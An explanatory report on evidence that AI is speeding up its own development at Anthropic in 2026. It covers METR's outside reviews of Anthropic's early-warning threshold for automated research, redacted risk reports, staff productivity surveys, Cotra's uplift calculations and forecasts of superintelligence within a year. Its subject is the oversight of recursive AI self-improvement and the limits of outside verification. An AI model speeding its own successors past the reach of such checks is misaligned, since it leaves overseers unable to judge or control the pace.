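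The lagging indicator is hard to trigger by accident, but it comes very late. In three months at five times the old speed, the company would make what used to be 15 months of progress before confirming that it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's twofold threshold should give an earlier warning, but also cause more arguments about whether Anthropic has crossed it.

In May 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR found the case inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, which METR considered too small and too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. METR asked for better surveys and more leading indicators.

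METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6 was released. METR's own tests had found weaknesses in key areas, and nobody had reported that the model had automated a field of research. Such evidence builds up only after a model has been in public use for a while, so outsiders don't have it for a model that stays inside the company.

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) applied the revised threshold to newer models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. Anthropic told the public that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR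 calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, went further after reading its separate assessment of the company in October, saying that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold by then.

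The difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small for any of these methods to measure, so the disagreement is mostly about what to do when the answer is uncertain. If Anthropic has to act only once it has more likely than not crossed the line, it will often act late, because the evidence arrives late. An early warning would work better if the company had to act as soon as a crossing became plausible, which on METR's reading would have been in July.

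Yudkowsky's argument has held up fairly well here. Anthropic set a numerical threshold in advance and gave outsiders unusual access, yet there was still no agreement about whether the threshold had been crossed. McCandlish promised a further report on where the company stands against its policy. METR published its verdict on the July models sixteen weeks after the date it applied to. In those sixteen weeks, Anthropic finished training two more models and, if research was running at twice its old speed, made more than seven months of progress at the old rate.

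## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI is probably already speeding up its own development, at least at Anthropic. METR's best estimate is that in October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, mainly because its researchers use AI so heavily. METR has seen more of the evidence than any other outsider, but it couldn't publish most of what persuaded it. A single doubling also doesn't show that the pace will keep rising.

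### Early figures

The first striking claim came in April 2026, when Anthropic put the gain in its employees' productivity at about a factor of four in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document describing the model's abilities and risks. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that it was unclear what this meant. On the most straightforward reading, AI was as valuable to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour without it. That is a demanding standard, because if coding takes up half of an engineer's day, doing it four times as fast gets the whole day's work done only 1.6 times as fast. Todd thought that spring that it was too early to call an acceleration, because Mythos was a single data point and extra compute might explain it.

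By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code, and a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code as in 2024. If Claude's share was 80%, people were still writing 1.6 times as much code as in 2024, and if it was 90%, they were writing 0.8 times as much. In both cases, most of Claude's code was in addition to what people used to write.

To estimate how much the extra code speeds up research, Kwa (2026), who works at METR, assumed that new code is as good and as concise as code written before 2025. Every economic model he tried then gave an uplift above 2 from coding agents alone. For example, if coding is a third of the job and research output rises as the cube root of the amount of code, eight times the code gives twice the research. If coding is half the job, the square root applies and the gain is 2.8-fold. If half of the new lines are padding, these gains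 fall to 1.6-fold and 2-fold. Kwa warns that others at METR disagree with him, and that Claude checked his mathematics but no second person did.

The share of research that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, but it is hard to extrapolate from only two figures. thezvi quotes Todd's projection that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. A straight line through the two figures reaches 100% in early 2028, while an S-shaped curve, which many new technologies follow, passes 90% about a year sooner.

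Researchers have modelled the feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development. Chan and colleagues thought the loop was too weak so far to cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues found the evidence inconclusive in a paper that METR discussed in a July note.

However, Anthropic's own estimates of its acceleration were rising. According to thezvi, the company's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7.

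### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic invited METR to do the assessment, and Salvaggio calls the resulting report "commissioned by Anthropic", but METR took no payment for it, only free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data. METR relies on donations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

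METR's team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcounts, staff surveys, and records of how efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become. It also interviewed about 15 staff members. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also didn't have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models. The team wrote about 100 pages before Anthropic made redactions.

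The remaining evidence is mainly a chart of AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). They now rise by about 29 points a year, so the earlier rate was about 15.

Based on everything they saw, most of the METR staff who worked on the project think Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. A large acceleration had seemed unlikely to them beforehand because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on growing compute, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to double the pace.

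METR is confident that training compute didn't cause the change. Anthropic trains its models on more compute every year, but it did so before October 2025 too. Steady growth in compute, such as fourfold a year, would have added the same number of points each year, so compute could have made the line steeper only by growing faster than before.

METR found no sign that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. A shortage could also keep progress from speeding up further without stopping it.

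### Whether the pace really doubled

The size of the acceleration depends on which models an analyst includes and which lines they draw through them.

| Estimate | Acceleration | Difference in method |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | Leaves out the newest unreleased models |
| METR, main result | 1.9 | Includes them |
| METR, alternative analyses | 1.1–2.9 | Varies the statistical methods, benchmarks and models |
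| METR, all developers | 1.4 | Adds other companies' models |
| Ord | 1.4 | Allows for a one-off jump at Mythos |
| dprkay | 1.63 | Fits a jump at Mythos and a new slope |

Rodriguez reports that most of METR's alternative analyses gave a figure near 2, so 1.1 and 2.9 are extremes. The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 might mean that the pace is still rising, but the two estimates share most of their data, and adding a few good models could also have raised the figure.

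Ord points out that Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. If the index rose 29 points in a year instead of 15, then by his figure of 1.4, about 6 of the extra 14 points would come from faster progress and 8 from the jump. His version and dprkay's both still show a smaller acceleration. METR's confidence about training compute counts against Ord's reading, because an unusually large run should have been visible in the compute figures METR saw, which readers don't have.

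A different objection is that Anthropic may have been catching up. The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (started in 2024), notes that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before they answer, and learn to do this by practising on problems with checkable answers. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused the change. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. If AI assistance had then added a second doubling, the best models overall should be improving about four times as fast as on the original trend, and they aren't. Each company seems to have sped up once, so Anthropic's speed-up may just be the same one OpenAI had a year earlier.

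This fits Epoch AI's finding that scores jumped with the arrival of reasoning models and then rose two to three times as fast as before. It would also explain why METR's figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers. METR accepts that Anthropic may have been catching up, but says the company's models may instead be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

The catching-up theory could be true even if AI now does much of the development work, since better reasoning training also produced better coding agents. But if Anthropic has only caught up, its line should stay straight at the new slope, whereas the line could keep getting steeper if Anthropic's models are speeding up their own development. nostalgebraist thinks the line has been roughly straight since the change, as far as the sparse data show, while METR reports signs that some growth rates have recently increased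 further.

Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result when he tried to check it with public data, but he says he came away convinced. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris also answers the critics, pointing out that the index is only the part of METR's case that Anthropic let it publish. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, which is a good reason to give its conclusion more weight than the chart alone would justify. But doing so means trusting a small team that admits to internal disagreement about what the evidence means.

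All of these estimates come from tasks whose answers a computer can check. Salvaggio argues that developers now train models on this kind of task, so the models' scores can rise quickly without similar progress in the other abilities needed for research. METR agrees that the index may exaggerate the acceleration for this reason, but adds that it has sometimes understated real progress. Rodriguez gives an example from mathematics, where test scores have not risen much faster than before, even as AI systems have begun to solve famous open problems.

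### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the present acceleration, and stresses how uncertain this is. At that share, AI alone has made progress 1.24 times as fast if the overall pace is 1.3 times the old one, and 2.6 times as fast if the pace has tripled. With Ord's figure of 1.4 for the overall pace, AI's contribution would be 1.32, just above the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected for the year.

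Part of the published case for AI's role is that progress sped up in October 2025, at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help. This timing is weak evidence on its own, because nostalgebraist says reasoning training also improved then, and METR thinks other causes played a large role in the first few months. However, METR thinks AI better explains why the faster pace has lasted. A burst of hiring, a new source of data or a single breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but its effect would probably have faded by now.

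Anthropic's staff describe AI mainly as an assistant. One researcher told METR that people had found promising directions because they can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". According to McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. But METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

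METR considers the staff polls behind the 12-fold productivity figure very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort. According to The Indian Express, the average was double what staff had reported a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5. If staff exaggerate by about the same factor each time, the doubling still suggests that the newer model helps more.

### From a doubling to a tenfold uplift

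An uplift of about 12 may seem incompatible with a company that progresses only twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the two figures fit together. She took no part in her METR colleagues' assessment and didn't see the unredacted report. Her calculation has four steps:

1. AI progress comes from more training compute and from better software. If each supplied half of the old growth and compute keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double, because the average of 3 and 1 is 2. If software supplied two-thirds of the old growth, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra allows for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it, and uses a range of 2 to 3.
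2. Better software needs both researchers and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and are on the borderline between substitutes and complements. The uplift to researchers is then the square of the speed-up in software, or 4 to 9.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. The number of human researchers grows no faster than before, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. After several months, the necessary uplift may be about 10.
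4. That is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff report.

Cotra uses "tenfold uplift" to mean that researchers do everything ten times as fast, as if they had ten days for every day that passes for everyone else. This would achieve much more than hiring ten times as many people.

The second step depends heavily on how well labour can replace experiments. The table shows the uplift needed at different elasticities of substitution (σ), using the production function from earlier and assuming experiment compute stays on its previous path.

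| σ | Software twice as fast | Software three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 (substitutes) | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| 1 (Cotra's assumption) | 4 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 4.6 | 14 |
| 0.5 (complements) | No uplift is enough | No uplift is enough |

If AI has made Anthropic's software progress two or three times as fast, σ is probably not as low as 0.5. That would help settle a question that Whitfill and Wu's older data left open. But such a speed-up could also happen with a low σ if Anthropic shifted more compute to experiments, or if its AI systems designed experiments that taught researchers more.

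Cotra doesn't give a formula for the third step, but the growth equation provides a rough check. Suppose software used to become three times as efficient each year, r is 1.9 (the central estimate for language models), and AI has driven the faster pace for six months. The uplift needed today is then about 7 if the pace of software progress has doubled, and 29 if it has tripled. If r is 1, the uplift needed is about 12 or 81. An uplift of ten is therefore a reasonable guess, but so is a much larger one.

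The match with the staff polls is less impressive than it looks, because the calculation turns very different uplifts into similar rates of progress. Working backwards through the first two steps, with software supplying half of the old growth, gives:

| Reported uplift | Speed-up in software | Overall acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (Mythos Preview) | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| About 6 (Mythos 5) | 2.4 | 1.7 |
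| 12 (strongest internal model) | 3.5 | 2.2 |

All three results fall within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so we can't use the index to determine whether the true uplift is 4 or 12. Cotra's argument therefore shows that a large uplift is compatible with a modest acceleration, but not how large the uplift is.

### Superintelligence within a year?

Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, with each model helping researchers build the next one sooner, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

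In the simplest version of this pattern, which Rodriguez describes, Anthropic has just made two years of progress in one year. The next two years' worth might take six months, the two after that three months, and the two after that six weeks. No matter how many steps follow, they would take no more than 12 months in total. This is the same argument as Solomonoff's, but with a measured starting point.

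The result depends on each step taking half as long as the one before. If each took 80% as long, Anthropic would make about 2.6 years of progress in the coming year, which is dramatic but far from unlimited. The halving comes from a single change of pace around October 2025, which METR attributes partly to causes other than AI, and nobody has yet measured a second halving.

Cotra's third step also makes compounding harder, because the uplift from AI has to keep growing just to stop progress from slowing down again. With the same assumptions as before and r at 1.9, uplift has to grow about threefold a year to hold software progress at twice its old pace, and tenfold a year to hold it at three times. The staff polls suggest that uplift doubled in a few months. If that took four months and continued, uplift would grow eightfold a year, which is more than enough to keep software progress accelerating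 from twice its old pace but not quite enough from three times. So even the optimistic estimates from Anthropic's own employees don't settle whether the loop is compounding, and at r = 1 uplift would have to grow much faster.

Naam's objection to extending benchmark trends applies here too. He finds that the gap between the forecasts and agents' real work grows every month. He uses little data from Anthropic, which has not published anything as detailed, so he hasn't shown that METR is wrong about Anthropic. But his objection is relevant to the next stage of Cotra's argument, because if a higher index score brings only a small gain in real research, the next model will speed up its successor less than the extrapolation assumes.

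METR thinks further progress could bring an even faster acceleration and calls this a significant risk, mainly because it saw no bottlenecks or steeply diminishing returns. Several forecasters have changed their minds since reading its report. Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong about how much progress would speed up in 2026, and that the report made him think superintelligence within one to two years is much more likely. Shlegeris gives about a one-in-three chance that AI companies build it within a year. These changes of mind all depend on the same eleven weeks of work, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. The forecasters also rely heavily on METR's judgement of material that few readers have seen.

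### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic changed its position within days of METR's report. In an amended prospectus for its stock-market listing, the company had warned that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. In a second amendment on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that Anthropic based this determination on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

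One day before that filing, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner sees no contradiction, since the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company expects its research to go. The filing is therefore evidence of what Anthropic's managers expect, not a new measurement. A company has legal reasons to be careful about such statements in a prospectus, but investors might also find it attractive that its AI is building better AI. However, METR thought the public version of Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration.

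On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in an essay that AI systems might soon be able to create their successors, though they cannot yet do so. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic is delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The company will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research to make later models more capable. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside the company can verify either measure.

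These delays will make the next year's evidence harder to interpret. If the index rises more slowly in early 2027, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the loop is weakening or Anthropic is holding it back.
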